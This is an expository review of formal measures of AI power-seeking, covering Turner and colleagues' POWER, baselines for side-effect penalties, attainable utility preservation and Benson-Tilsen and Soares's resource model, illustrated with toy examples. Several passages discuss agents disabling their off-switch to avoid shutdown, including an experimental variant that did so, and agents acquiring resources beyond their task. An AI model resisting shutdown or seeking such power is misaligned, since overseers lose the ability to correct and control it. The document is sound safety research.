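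The first critic then gave a more realistic example, a sales chatbot whose state is the whole text of the conversation, including anything it writes after the customer has closed the window. Turner agreed that POWER would be constant here but saw no problem, because arbitrary goals about text do not favour any particular message. Strictly, POWER is constant only if the conversation is endless, which the theorems for finite MDPs do not cover. If its length is limited, POWER is equal only between states with the same number of messages left. The critic also argued that a sufficiently detailed description of the physical world can serve as a log even if no one keeps one. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the positions of all the atoms may be enough to work out what the agent did earlier.

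Turner's best reply is that destruction is still a dead end with low POWER, because an ordinary security camera stops recording a robot's choices when the robot is blown up. Only a supernatural log would keep recording the choices of a robot that no longer exists. This answers the objection for destruction but not for imprisonment, since the prisoner can keep adding to the transcript.

A suitable goal distribution resolves both cases, as it did with the useless switches. If states that differ only in the transcript always have the same reward, the prisoner's POWER returns to 1/2. Turner and his critic both accepted that realistic goals have more structure than independent random rewards, and suggested giving simpler reward functions a higher probability. But someone who counts permutations cannot use this remedy, because the orbit includes goals that reward some transcripts and not others.

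The amount of POWER depends on the agent's encoding, even though Turner is right that no one can invent extra states once that encoding is known. Two prisoners in identical cells can have different POWER under uniform rewards just because one model includes a transcript and the other does not, yet no one would say that the transcript makes a prisoner powerful. If the agent does not exist yet, we also have to guess its encoding.

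### Competence

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give strange results. For any given person, some policy picks a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. For example, if one of the thousand scratch cards on a shop counter has the jackpot, an optimal policy picks that card, so POWER treats every customer as able to win. The problem does not arise when the draw takes place after the tickets are sold, because then no policy does better than chance.

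Their alternative measures how well the agent would do with the policies that it can actually come up with. A function called pol takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, which is informally the best one that the agent knows about. The new measure is

POWERᵖᵒˡ(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[Vᵖᵒˡ(s′, γ)]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches after its first action, and Vᵖᵒˡ is the value of following its own policy from there. The average is over goals and over any randomness in the policy or the environment. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this equals ordinary POWER.

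Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with an environment that has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. Half the actions at the entrance lead to a left-hand room and half to a right-hand room. In the left-hand room, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. In the right-hand room, one action leads to a third terminal state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. An agent that explores by trial and error soon learns how to reach the first, second and fifth states, but it will almost certainly never find the third or fourth.

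With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the amounts are as follows.

| What the agent knows | Entrance | Left-hand room | Right-hand room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three outcomes | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that acts at random does no better than one with a single possible future, because its behaviour doesn't depend on its goal. An agent that knows three outcomes has more power in the left-hand room, where it can choose between two of them, than in the right-hand room, where it can reach only one. An agent that knows all five has more power in the right-hand room. An observer who assumes perfect planning would therefore conclude that an agent that knows only three loses power by going left, although it gains power given its actual abilities.

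Extra options can never lower an optimal agent's POWER, because the agent can ignore them, but they can lower the POWER of an incompetent agent. For example, an agent that always picked the worst of three terminal states would have a POWER of 1/4, less than the 1/2 it would have at a dead end.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) also drop the assumption of optimal planning, but they study what agents tend to do instead of measuring how much power a situation gives them. They consider decision-making that ranges from optimal to random, including choices an agent makes after learning from its environment.

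Under POWERᵖᵒˡ, an agent can gain power without moving, by becoming better at planning. At the entrance, learning how to reach the two rare outcomes raises the agent's power from 3/4 to 5/6. The definition has a gap, because it holds the agent's knowledge fixed when calculating a state's value. If one room contained a map of the whole building, going there would not increase the agent's measured power until someone updated pol to include what the agent had learned.

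## Comparing an action with its alternatives

POWER describes a situation. To describe what an agent does, Turner and colleagues compare the situations that its possible actions lead to. In the current version of their paper, Definition 5.6 states that at state s and discount rate γ, action a seeks more POWER than action a′ when

E[POWER(next state after a, γ)] ≥ E[POWER(next state after a′, γ)]

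E averages over chance outcomes, so the probability of success matters. Suppose a successful theft would leave the clown with a choice of three permanent ways of life, a failed theft would put him in prison with only one, and staying at home would leave him with two. With uniform random rewards, these outcomes have a POWER of 3/4, 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. If the theft succeeds with probability p, attempting it has an expected POWER of 1/2 + p/4, which exceeds 2/3 when p does. The clown's chance is 0.7, so the attempt seeks slightly more POWER than staying at home (0.675 against 0.667). If his chance were 0.6, he would seek less POWER by attempting the theft than by staying at home, however much he wanted the money.

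### Ties

Under the definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if its expected POWER is at least as great, so two actions with equal expected POWER each seek "more" POWER than the other. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post that introduces the theory, Turner instead requires the expected POWER to be strictly greater, as did an earlier version of the paper.

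The difference hardly matters if the definition only ranks the actions available at a state, since rankings can contain ties. It matters a good deal to anyone who uses the ranking to give a yes-or-no verdict on a single action, because they must also decide whether the action has to rank above every alternative or just one.

An agent faces four doors. Two lead to rooms with a choice of three terminal states (POWER 3/4 each), one leads to a room with a choice of two (POWER 2/3), and one leads to a dead end (POWER 1/2). A second agent faces four doors that all lead to dead ends. The table shows how many doors count as power-seeking under four possible rules.

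| An action is power-seeking if its expected POWER is | Four mixed doors | Four dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| at least as great as every alternative's | 2 | 4 |
| greater than every alternative's | 0 | 0 |
| at least as great as some alternative's | 3 | 4 |
| greater than some alternative's | 3 | 0 |

If ties count, the agent surrounded by dead ends is seeking power whatever it does. If ties don't count and the action must beat every alternative, an agent that walks into one of the two best rooms is not seeking power, because the other room is just as good. The last rule avoids both results, but under it, entering the two-option room counts as power-seeking only because there is a dead end next to it, and would no longer count if the dead end were bricked up.

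The paper offers a comparison, not a classification, so none of this is a mistake in it. But a sentence such as "the agent's action was power-seeking" is incomplete until the speaker names the alternative to which the action is being compared.

### More than the alternative and more than before

The definition compares two possible next states and leaves out the present one. It therefore does not require an agent to end up with more power than it had before, which is what "gaining power" usually means in ordinary speech.

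An example in Turner's *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* shows how easy it is to confuse gaining power with having more power than an alternative would give. A person can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. College is still open to them after trade school. Turner writes that going to trade school "increases your power". For a very farsighted person with uniform random rewards, POWER is 3/4 at the beginning, since all three careers are within reach. It is still 3/4 at trade school, but 2/3 at college. Trade school therefore gives more POWER than college, but no more than the person had at the beginning.

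An action can also increase an agent's POWER while seeking less power than an alternative. Suppose a trainee must join one of two departments. The larger one leads to any of eleven permanent jobs, and the smaller one to any of ten of those eleven. At γ = 0.5, her POWER before she chooses is at most 0.79, because much of the weight falls on the next step, when she will be in a department but not yet in a job. Her POWER would be 10/11 (0.909) in the smaller department and 11/12 (0.917) in the larger one. Joining the smaller department therefore clearly raises her POWER, although joining the larger one would raise it slightly more.

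### The limit of farsightedness

For an agent that cares about the distant future as much as the present, only one of these two ideas is of any use. The fifth version of the paper by Turner and colleagues contains a theorem about deterministic MDPs, in which every action has a certain result. If an agent can get from state s to state s′, then

POWER(s, 1) ≥ POWER(s′, 1)

The argument is short. Suppose the trip from s to s′ takes k steps. One plan available at s is to make the trip and then do whatever is best from s′. Since rewards are never below 0, this gives

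V*(s, γ) ≥ γᵏ V*(s′, γ)

for every reward function. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ turns the values into average rewards per step. As γ approaches 1, so does γᵏ, and the cost of the trip disappears. The best long-run average reward available from s is therefore at least as high as the best available from s′. This holds for each goal separately, so it also holds for the average over goals, which is POWER.

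The theorem also shows when POWER falls. In a finite deterministic world, a farsighted agent can always do best by settling into a loop of states, which may be a single terminal state. POWER is lower at s′ than at s exactly when the agent can reach some loop from s but not from s′. It then can't reach any state on that loop from s′, since it could follow the loop from there. If a goal gives the states on the loop rewards near 1 and all other states rewards near 0, the agent can average nearly 1 from s but almost nothing from s′. Such goals have a positive probability when rewards are uniformly distributed, so they lower the average over goals at s′.

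It follows that no path ever raises POWER at γ = 1. Whatever the agent could do after a move, it could already do before the move, by making the move first. (The same is true of the decision trees that Tarsney uses, where every lottery available after a choice was available before it.)

Suppose the clown is very farsighted, the theft is certain to succeed, and tonight is his only chance. If he steals, he can settle into any of three ways of life, and if he stays at home, he can settle into either of two others. Before he decides, he can reach all five, so his POWER is 5/6. Stealing lowers it to 3/4 and staying at home lowers it to 2/3. Stealing seeks more POWER than staying at home only because he loses 0.083 instead of 0.167. For an agent like this, "gaining power" can at most mean losing less than it would have lost by acting differently.

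Chance changes the result only a little. Suppose an agent has to toss a coin that leads either to a choice of three terminal states, where its POWER is 3/4, or to a dead end, where it is 1/2. Its POWER before the toss is 5/8, so a lucky toss raises it. But Turner and colleagues show in a later version that at γ = 1 no action raises the agent's POWER in expectation.

This differs a lot from how people talk about power. We say that a politician gained power by winning an election, even if we could have expected her to win all along. But her POWER at γ = 1 already included the office from the day she became able to get it.

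### A path without choices

At lower discount rates, POWER can rise along a path because options several steps away count for less than close ones. The clearest case is a two-step corridor, like the one described earlier, that leads to a room with a choice of three terminal states. At γ = 0.9, the agent's POWER along this path is as follows.

| Position | Actions available | POWER |
|---|---|---|
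| Entrance | 1 | 0.7025 |
| Halfway | 1 | 0.725 |
| Room | 3 | 0.75 |

The agent's POWER rises at every step, but it never has an alternative, so it cannot be seeking more POWER than another action would give it. Similarly, a seventeen-year-old who will inherit a fortune at eighteen will gain many options just by waiting.

In fact the corridor produces the fastest rise possible. Turner and colleagues prove a lower bound on present POWER which, for uniform rewards, is

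POWER(s, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)/2 + γ × (the highest expected POWER that any action leads to)

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides shows that the part of an agent's POWER above the minimum of 1/2 grows in expectation by a factor of at most 1/γ per step. In the corridor, this part is 0.2025, then 0.225, then 0.25, each the previous value divided by 0.9. Extra choices can only slow the growth, because they add to the POWER the agent already has. An agent with no choices would therefore score highest on a measure of power-seeking based on the rate at which POWER rises.

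Adding a door at the corridor's entrance that leads to a dead end reverses both verdicts. The agent's POWER at the entrance is now 0.760, since it can take the dead end whenever its goal favours that. Walking on still leads to the halfway point, where POWER is 0.725.

| | POWER at the entrance | POWER after walking on | More than before? | More than an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No door | 0.7025 | 0.725 | yes | there is none |
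| Door to a dead end | 0.760 | 0.725 | no | yes (0.725 against 0.5) |

The agent takes the same step in both rows and has the same possibilities open to it afterward. The rows differ only in an option the agent gives up by taking that step.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is whatever an action or its outcome is compared with. The paper's definition allows any other available action as the baseline, so two people can apply it correctly and get different answers because they compare the action with different alternatives. One way to avoid this is to fix the baseline in advance. The usual candidates are doing nothing and the agent's starting state.

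The effects of doing nothing depend on the environment, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose a very farsighted agent stands at a crossroads. One road leads to Early, where it can choose between two terminal states, and the other to Late, where it can eventually choose among three. It can also wait at the crossroads indefinitely. Waiting keeps six permanent outcomes open, the five terminal states and the crossroads, so its POWER there is 6/7, or 0.857. In a second version, a flood is coming, and an agent that waits for even one step is swept into a sixth terminal state. Its POWER before it moves is again 0.857, but waiting now reduces it to 1/2. The table shows how the POWER of Late, which is 0.75 at γ = 1, compares with each baseline.

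| Baseline | Waiting is safe | Waiting leads to the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the road to Early | +0.083 | +0.083 |
| Doing nothing | −0.107 | +0.250 |
| Starting state | −0.107 | −0.107 |

When waiting is safe, it is the most POWER-seeking thing the agent can do. Turner and colleagues prove that when γ = 1, no action seeks more POWER than one that leaves the agent where it is. An agent that waited at the crossroads forever would therefore rank highest for power-seeking, although Turner points out that few goals would make this the best plan.

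Comparing an action with doing nothing makes almost any action look like power-seeking when doing nothing is dangerous. A driver who lets go of the wheel will soon be able to do very little, so every ordinary turn of the wheel counts as a large gain in power.

Using the starting state as the baseline avoids this dependence on what happens to an idle agent, but it has the same problem as "more than before". A farsighted agent in a deterministic world can never have more power than it had in its starting state, so nothing it does would count as power-seeking.

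### Attainable utility preservation

Researchers met these choices in practical form when they tried to build agents that carry out a task without causing side effects. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ, which have nothing to do with the task. The agent then receives

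R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the value, for auxiliary goal i, of taking action a now and acting optimally for that goal afterwards. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and dividing by the second sum expresses the change as a share of what the agent could achieve anyway. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

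For example, suppose a robot stands outside a locked storeroom with the key beside it. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step spent in the storeroom. At γ = 0.9, this goal is worth 9 to a robot that has the key and can go in on the next step, and 8.1 to a robot that must take the key first. Discounted by one more step, taking the key now is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and doing nothing now is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The difference is 0.81, which is a ninth of 7.29, or about 0.11 as a fraction. If λ is 1, the robot will take the key only if that helps its real task by more than this fraction.

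The penalty is closely related to the definition of POWER-seeking. Suppose the auxiliary goals are a large sample from the goal distribution, and every state has the same average reward. Without the absolute value signs, the average difference between the two Q values would be

γ²/(1 − γ) × (expected POWER after a − expected POWER after doing nothing)

so the penalty would measure how much more POWER the action seeks than inaction does. The absolute value signs change this in two ways. The agent pays for losing abilities as well as for gaining them, and gains for one goal do not cancel losses for another. If an agent that does nothing will end up eating candy for ever, switching to chocolate for ever makes no difference to its POWER, which is 1/2 either way. But with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the average absolute difference is 3, because nearly every goal prefers one sweet to the other.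 Attainable utility preservation is thus a graded measure of how much an action changes the agent's abilities, and a high score does not show that they have increased.

The 2020 experiments used random auxiliary reward functions and small gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares on a board. In three tasks, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, or disabling its off-switch. Two other tasks involved conveyor belts. The agent with the full penalty behaved as its designers wanted in all five. A variant penalized only for losing abilities disabled the off-switch, since staying switched on is not a loss. In a follow-up from the same year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported that a penalty based on a single random auxiliary goal also reduced side effects in a much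 larger simulated world. These are early results with simple agents, useful here mainly because they show what each baseline rewards.

### Actions that the agent later undoes

The conveyor belt tests were designed to distinguish the baselines. In one, a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the other, the belt is carrying food to a person, and the agent should leave it alone. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studied the same problem with a different penalty. This penalty is the average, over all states, of how much harder each state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero. Both groups found the same pattern.

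| Baseline | Vase | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the agent rescues it and leaves it safe | the agent stops it from arriving |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | the agent rescues it, then puts it back on the belt | the agent lets it pass |
| Doing nothing on this step (stepwise) | the agent rescues it and leaves it safe | the agent lets it pass |

If an agent is penalized for any difference from the starting state, it is penalized even for changes it didn't cause, so it keeps the food from being eaten. If the comparison is instead with a world in which the agent never acted, it has no reason to interfere with the food. But the vase breaks in that world, so the agent collects its reward for rescuing the vase and then lets it break to cancel the side effect. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.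 Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, and putting it back where it would break counts as a new change.

The stepwise baseline has a less welcome effect when the thing to be undone is a gain of power. Suppose the robot takes the storeroom key, holds it for two steps, hangs it up again and then idles for two steps. The auxiliary goal is worth 9 with the key and 8.1 without it. Leaving out the scaling and the factor γ, it pays these amounts:

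| Step | Action | Stepwise baseline | Starting-state baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes the key | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | holds it | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | holds it | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | returns it | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | idles | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | idles | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Total if it keeps the key | | 0.9 | 5.4 |

Returning the key doubles the robot's penalty under the stepwise baseline but halves it under the starting-state baseline. A designer who wants a robot to return whatever it borrows should prefer the starting-state baseline here, even though that baseline made the agent interfere with the food. In a similar example from Krakovna, an agent opens the front door on its way out, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. Closing the door undoes the agent's own action, and in this case the agent obviously should do it.

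The amounts in the table are small because the robot can pick up the key at any time, so taking it now saves only one step. But if a guard will lock the key away unless the robot takes it at once, the auxiliary goal is still worth 8.1 at the start and 9 once the robot has the key, but 0 once the key is locked away. Compared with doing nothing, taking the key now changes the goal's value by 9. Compared with the starting state, taking it changes the value by only 0.9, while leaving it changes the value by 8.1. A penalty based on the starting state would therefore push the robot to take the key. This is another form of the reachability theorem, since the starting state's value already includes everything the robot could go on to get.

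An off-switch is a similar case. If people are about to turn an agent off, disabling the switch only preserves the abilities it started with, while accepting shutdown removes them, so disabling the switch doesn't count as a gain relative to the starting point. Compared with doing nothing, it more sensibly counts as a large gain, but only if the comparison looks far enough ahead. With two steps to go before shutdown, an agent that does nothing for one step can still disable the switch on the next, so acting now seems to gain it very little. The remedy in this line of work is to have the agent do nothing for many steps, both with and without first taking the action, and compare its abilities at the end, when the agent that left the switch alone has been shut down.

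Krakovna and colleagues' penalty would not discourage disabling the switch even with the longer comparison, because it counts only states that have become harder to reach. Turner and colleagues also object to reachability as a measure of power because it ignores how long an agent can stay in the states it reaches. A robot that can pass through the storeroom once and a robot that can settle there may have the same reachability score. If the goal gives a reward for each step spent in the storeroom, then at γ = 0.9 the first robot can get one reward there and the second can get the equivalent of ten.

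## Agents that gain resources and then give them up

Comparing actions gives one verdict on the clown's theft and another on his fire, but no verdict on the whole evening. Turner and colleagues show the same pattern in a small graph. From state 1, the agent can move to state 2 or to terminal state 3. From state 2, it can move to terminal state 4 or to state 5, which leads to two more terminal states, numbered 6 and 7 here.

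Suppose the theft always succeeds. Then state 1 is the start of the clown's evening, in state 2 he is holding the money, state 3 is a quiet life at home, and state 4 is the pile of ashes. In state 5 he has put the money away and can use it for either of two permanent ways of life.

### The theft and the fire

With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 1, only the clown's final state matters to him. If he can reach n terminal states, his POWER is n/(n + 1).

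| State | Terminal states he can reach | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before the theft | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4/5 |
| 2, holding the money | 4, 6, 7 | 3/4 |
| 3, at home | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4, ashes | 4 | 1/2 |
| 5, money put away | 6, 7 | 2/3 |

Stealing takes him to state 2 instead of state 3, which leaves him with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 more POWER than the alternative would. Burning takes him to state 4 instead of state 5, which leaves him with 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 less than the alternative would. His POWER falls at both steps, from 4/5 to 3/4 to 1/2, as it must for a farsighted agent in a world without chance.

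The pattern does not depend on γ. A clown in state 2 must spend a step in state 5 before reaching state 6 or 7. He therefore compares the reward of state 4 with a mixture that gives weight 1 − γ to state 5 and weight γ to the better of states 6 and 7. On average, the larger of the two is 2/3 + γ²/12, which is the POWER of state 2. Stealing thus gives between 1/6 (at γ = 0) and 1/4 (at γ = 1) more POWER than staying at home, and burning always gives 1/6 less than the alternative. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the clown's policy maximally seeks POWER at the first choice and minimally seeks it at the second.

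Each of the four terminal states is equally likely to have the highest reward. For a farsighted clown, stealing and burning is therefore optimal for 1/4 of reward functions, staying at home for another 1/4, and stealing and keeping for the remaining 1/2. An onlooker who sees the theft can rule out the reward functions that favour staying at home, and for one in three of the rest, the clown will burn what it stole.

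Some paths that gain POWER and then discard it are never the best plan. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a traveller can go straight to an airport, which offers a choice of two permanent destinations, or to a hotel, where she can stay for ever or go on to the airport later. At γ = 1 the hotel has a POWER of 3/4 and the airport 2/3, so going to the hotel seeks more POWER. Suppose staying at the hotel is worth h per step to her and going straight to the airport is worth a. Stopping at the hotel for one step and then going on is worth (1 − γ)h + γa, a weighted average that cannot exceed the larger of h and a. If she wants to end up at one of the destinations, stopping at the hotel only delays her, unless she likes the hotel exactly as much. The clown's theft is different because he has to get the money before he can burn it.

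### Rules for a whole trajectory

A rule could turn the verdicts on single steps into a verdict on the evening in several ways. It could require at least one step to beat its alternative, or every step to do at least as well as its alternative. It could compare the clown's POWER at the start with his POWER at the end, or with the highest POWER he has after the start. It could also add up the margins by which each step beats or falls short of its alternative. Here are the results at γ = 1.

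| Rule | Stays at home (1, 3) | Steals and burns (1, 2, 4) | Steals, keeps and settles (1, 2, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any step beats its alternative | no | yes | yes |
| Every step at least equals its alternative | no | no | yes |
| End against start | no (−0.30) | no (−0.30) | no (−0.30) |
| Peak after the start against start | no (−0.30) | no (−0.05) | no (−0.05) |
| Sum of margins | no (−0.25) | yes (+0.08) | yes (+0.42) |

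The end-against-start rule does not distinguish the thief who burns the money from the man who stayed at home, because both finish in a terminal state with a POWER of 1/2. It also does not identify the thief who kept the money once he has settled into one of his two ways of life. The date of the comparison matters for him, because after two steps he has a POWER of 2/3 while the other two have 1/2. But no date after the fire separates the burner from the man at home.

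Recording the change in POWER at every step and adding up the changes doesn't help. The burner's changes are −1/20 and −1/4, which add up to −3/10, and the man at home loses 3/10 in a single step. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of attempts to stop AI systems from changing the world more than they need to, describe a penalty with the same property. It charges the agent at each step for

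γ × (distance of the next state from the baseline) − (distance of the present state from the baseline)

When later penalties are discounted and all the penalties are added up, each distance in the middle of the trajectory appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the agent began at the baseline, the total penalty therefore depends only on the discounted distance of its final state, even though the agent was assessed at every step.

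An end-state rule is useful for finding out what an agent still has. If the clown has burned the money, the police know he can't use it to pay for another robbery. But the rule doesn't count the power he had while he held the money, which mattered to the people living near him.

The neighbour needs to know the agent's peak, its highest POWER after the start, which is 3/4 for both thieves and 1/2 for the man at home. The peak measures how much the agent could have done at the most dangerous moment, whatever it actually did. Comparing the peak with the starting POWER is useless at γ = 1, because a farsighted agent in a deterministic world never exceeds its starting POWER. The peak also does not show that the agent sought anything. If an heir with γ = 0.9 waits two steps for a fortune and then gives it all away, his POWER rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and then falls to 1/2. His peak is above his starting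 POWER, although he never had an alternative to inheriting.

Any-step and every-step rules work best on short trajectories. If an agent faces ten choices between two options that differ in POWER and picks at random each time, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of picking the higher-POWER option at least once and a 0.1 per cent chance of picking it every time. On a long trajectory, almost every agent therefore counts as power-seeking under the any-step rule, and almost none does under the every-step rule. The any-step rule is still useful for finding steps that deserve a closer look. An agent that meets the every-step rule never gives up more options than it has to, and it may never use the ones it keeps.

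The sum of margins is the only rule of the five that puts the three evenings in the order most people would expect. It also responds to time preference, since for the clown who burns the money it equals γ²/12, which is only 0.02 at γ = 0.5. However, it depends heavily on how many chances to lose POWER the agent passes up. A robot standing next to a door that leads to a dead end can wait there as long as it likes, so its POWER at γ = 1 is 2/3, and each step of waiting adds a margin of 1/6 over going through the door. After 100 steps its total is 16.7, forty times that of the thief who kept the money. Dividing the time into shorter steps would raise the total further. With more than two actions to choose from, someone also has to decide which alternative each action is compared with.

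A compromise is to judge the trajectory in stretches. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing for the same period. If the period covers both the theft and the fire, the clown has gained nothing by the end of it. If it covers only one step, the theft counts by itself. Naiff and Goel see some merit in a short period, because an agent should sometimes undo what it has just done, as with the open front door. They are more wary of long periods, because people may have made plans that rely on a change made long ago, and undoing it could then do severe harm.

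### Ranking policies

A trajectory shows only the choices the agent faced. An appendix to an earlier version of the paper by Turner and colleagues ranks whole policies instead. One policy seeks at least as much POWER as another if, in every state, its action seeks at least as much POWER as the other policy's action.

For the clown, this gives four policies, ignoring the tie between states 6 and 7. "Steal, and keep any money" ranks highest, and "stay at home, and burn any money" ranks lowest. The other two, "steal, and burn any money" and "stay at home, and keep any money", can't be ranked against each other, because each seeks more POWER than the other in one state and less in another.

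The phrase "in every state" includes states that the agent never reaches. Suppose two men stay at home all their lives. The first would have burned the money if he had ever had it, and the second would not have. The clown who steals and burns the money ranks above the first man but cannot be ranked against the second, even though the two men behaved identically.

The definition also ranks a smaller share of policy pairs as the number of choices grows. If ten states each offer two unequal actions, it can rank only 11 per cent of pairs, and with twenty such states it can rank fewer than 1 per cent. Turner and colleagues accept this. They deny that a policy simply does or doesn't seek POWER, and they care more about finding the situations in which a policy seeks a lot of POWER.

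### Destroying, spending, handing over and lending

POWER distinguishes only some of the ways people give things up. The clown is left with a POWER of 1/2 whether he burns the money or uses it to buy a circus and runs the circus for the rest of his life. Turner and colleagues compare an agent that uses up its POWER to a consumer, who earns money in order to spend it.

An observer has to know an agent's goal to tell whether it is spending resources or destroying them. Suppose the two clowns from the decision tree both steal the money and burn it. The ashes are worth 0.3 to the clown who wants wealth and 1 to the clown who loves a bonfire.

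| | Before the theft | Holding the money | After the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER (goal unknown) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Best outcome open to the clown who loves a bonfire | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best outcome open to the clown who wants wealth | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The bonfire-lover has spent his power on what he wanted. The clown who wants wealth has wasted his, because the best outcome he can now get is worse by his own standards. A fall in POWER is therefore a sign of waste if the agent's best attainable outcome also gets worse, and of spending if it doesn't.

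In a world without chance, a farsighted agent that plans perfectly never wastes power in this sense, because it never puts its best outcome out of reach. If the clown plans optimally, then only an unusual goal can explain the fire, and a quarter of reward functions on the graph give it such a goal. Without the assumption of optimal planning, the clown may also have made a mistake.

If the clown cannot get the money back, giving it away lowers his POWER as much as burning it does, but it can also raise the recipient's POWER. If she had only one possible future before and can now choose among three, her POWER has risen from 1/2 to 3/4. A record of only the clown's POWER shows his loss but not where the money went.

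Lending is the case that POWER handles best. In the current version of the paper, Proposition 5.5 slightly tightens the bound on how much POWER can change in a step that the agent is certain to be able to undo at once. If all rewards lie between b and c, the change is at most

(c − b)(1 − γ)

To see why, suppose the clown has lent the money out and can have it back on the next step. He can take it back and then do whatever he would have done without lending it. This delays him by one step, which has a weight of 1 − γ, and he can lose at most c − b on that step, so his loss is at most (c − b)(1 − γ). If getting the money back takes k steps, the same reasoning gives a limit of (c − b)(1 − γᵏ). The table shows the largest possible loss when rewards run from 0 to 1 and each step is a day.

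| Time to get the money back | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A week | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 30 days | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0 |

These are upper limits, and the actual loss is often much smaller. Reversibility comes in degrees, and a loan that greatly lowers an impatient agent's POWER can leave a patient agent's almost unchanged. The limits also mean that an agent can't lower its POWER much by pretending to give something up. If the clown hides the money under the floorboards, an inventory of his pockets shows that he has lost everything, but his POWER has hardly changed.

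The bound covers only the agent's own position. Someone who was counting on the loan may lose a great deal when the clown asks for the money back.

### A model with explicit resources

POWER does not separately represent money, energy or anything else an agent might hold, but an older model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) does. Their paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, aims to put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. Thorstad notes that most later theorems on power-seeking build on the model by Turner and colleagues, and names this paper as the exception.

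Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent has a pool of resources. At each step it allocates some of them to each region, which determines the actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The returned and new resources join the unallocated ones to form the next step's pool. The agent eventually halts, and its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. Leftover resources and the regions' earlier states add nothing to its utility.

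They call an action null if it produces no resources beyond those the agent put in. This yes-or-no definition applies to single actions. They ask whether an agent will take non-null actions in a region it doesn't care about, meaning one whose states it all values equally.

The answer depends on whether the region offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions, at least one of them non-null, in which every action returns at least the resources that went into it. They have in mind projects such as building solar panels, which uses energy at first and returns it later. But their formal condition applies at every step, so panels that take a year to return the energy used to build them qualify only if a step lasts at least a year. The model allows an agent to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but such a plan is not a cheap lunch under their definition.

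They prove three main results:

- If a cheap lunch is compatible with some optimal strategy, meaning that it needs only resources which that strategy leaves free, then at least one optimal strategy takes a non-null action in the region.
- If the resources from the cheap lunch also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in the region.
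- The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

For example, suppose the agent can achieve a value of 10 in the rest of the universe without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth 3 to the agent, it will take the resources. If the difference is worth 5, the theorem does not determine whether it will.

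The weaker first result allows behaviour like the clown's. If extra resources are of no further use, taking them and throwing them away is as good as leaving them alone, so an optimal agent might do either.

### Energy that the agent gains and spends

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or vice versa. The agent's utility is a weighted count of the 1s at the end, with a weight for each region.

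Suppose region H contains 101 and has a weight of 0, region A contains 000 and has a weight of 1, and the agent starts without energy. The agent does best by burning all three bits in H and using the energy to fill A with 1s, for a utility of 3. It can use the energy as it burns the bits, or burn them all first.

| Plan | Energy held, from the start to the end | Peak | End minus start | Total gained |
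|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn and spend together | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Burn everything first | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The agent ends up with as much energy as it started with, so comparing the end with the start misses the destruction of H. The peak energy differs between the two plans, although both do the same damage. Only the total energy gained, ignoring spending, matches the damage to H, and it is the figure that would matter to any people living there.

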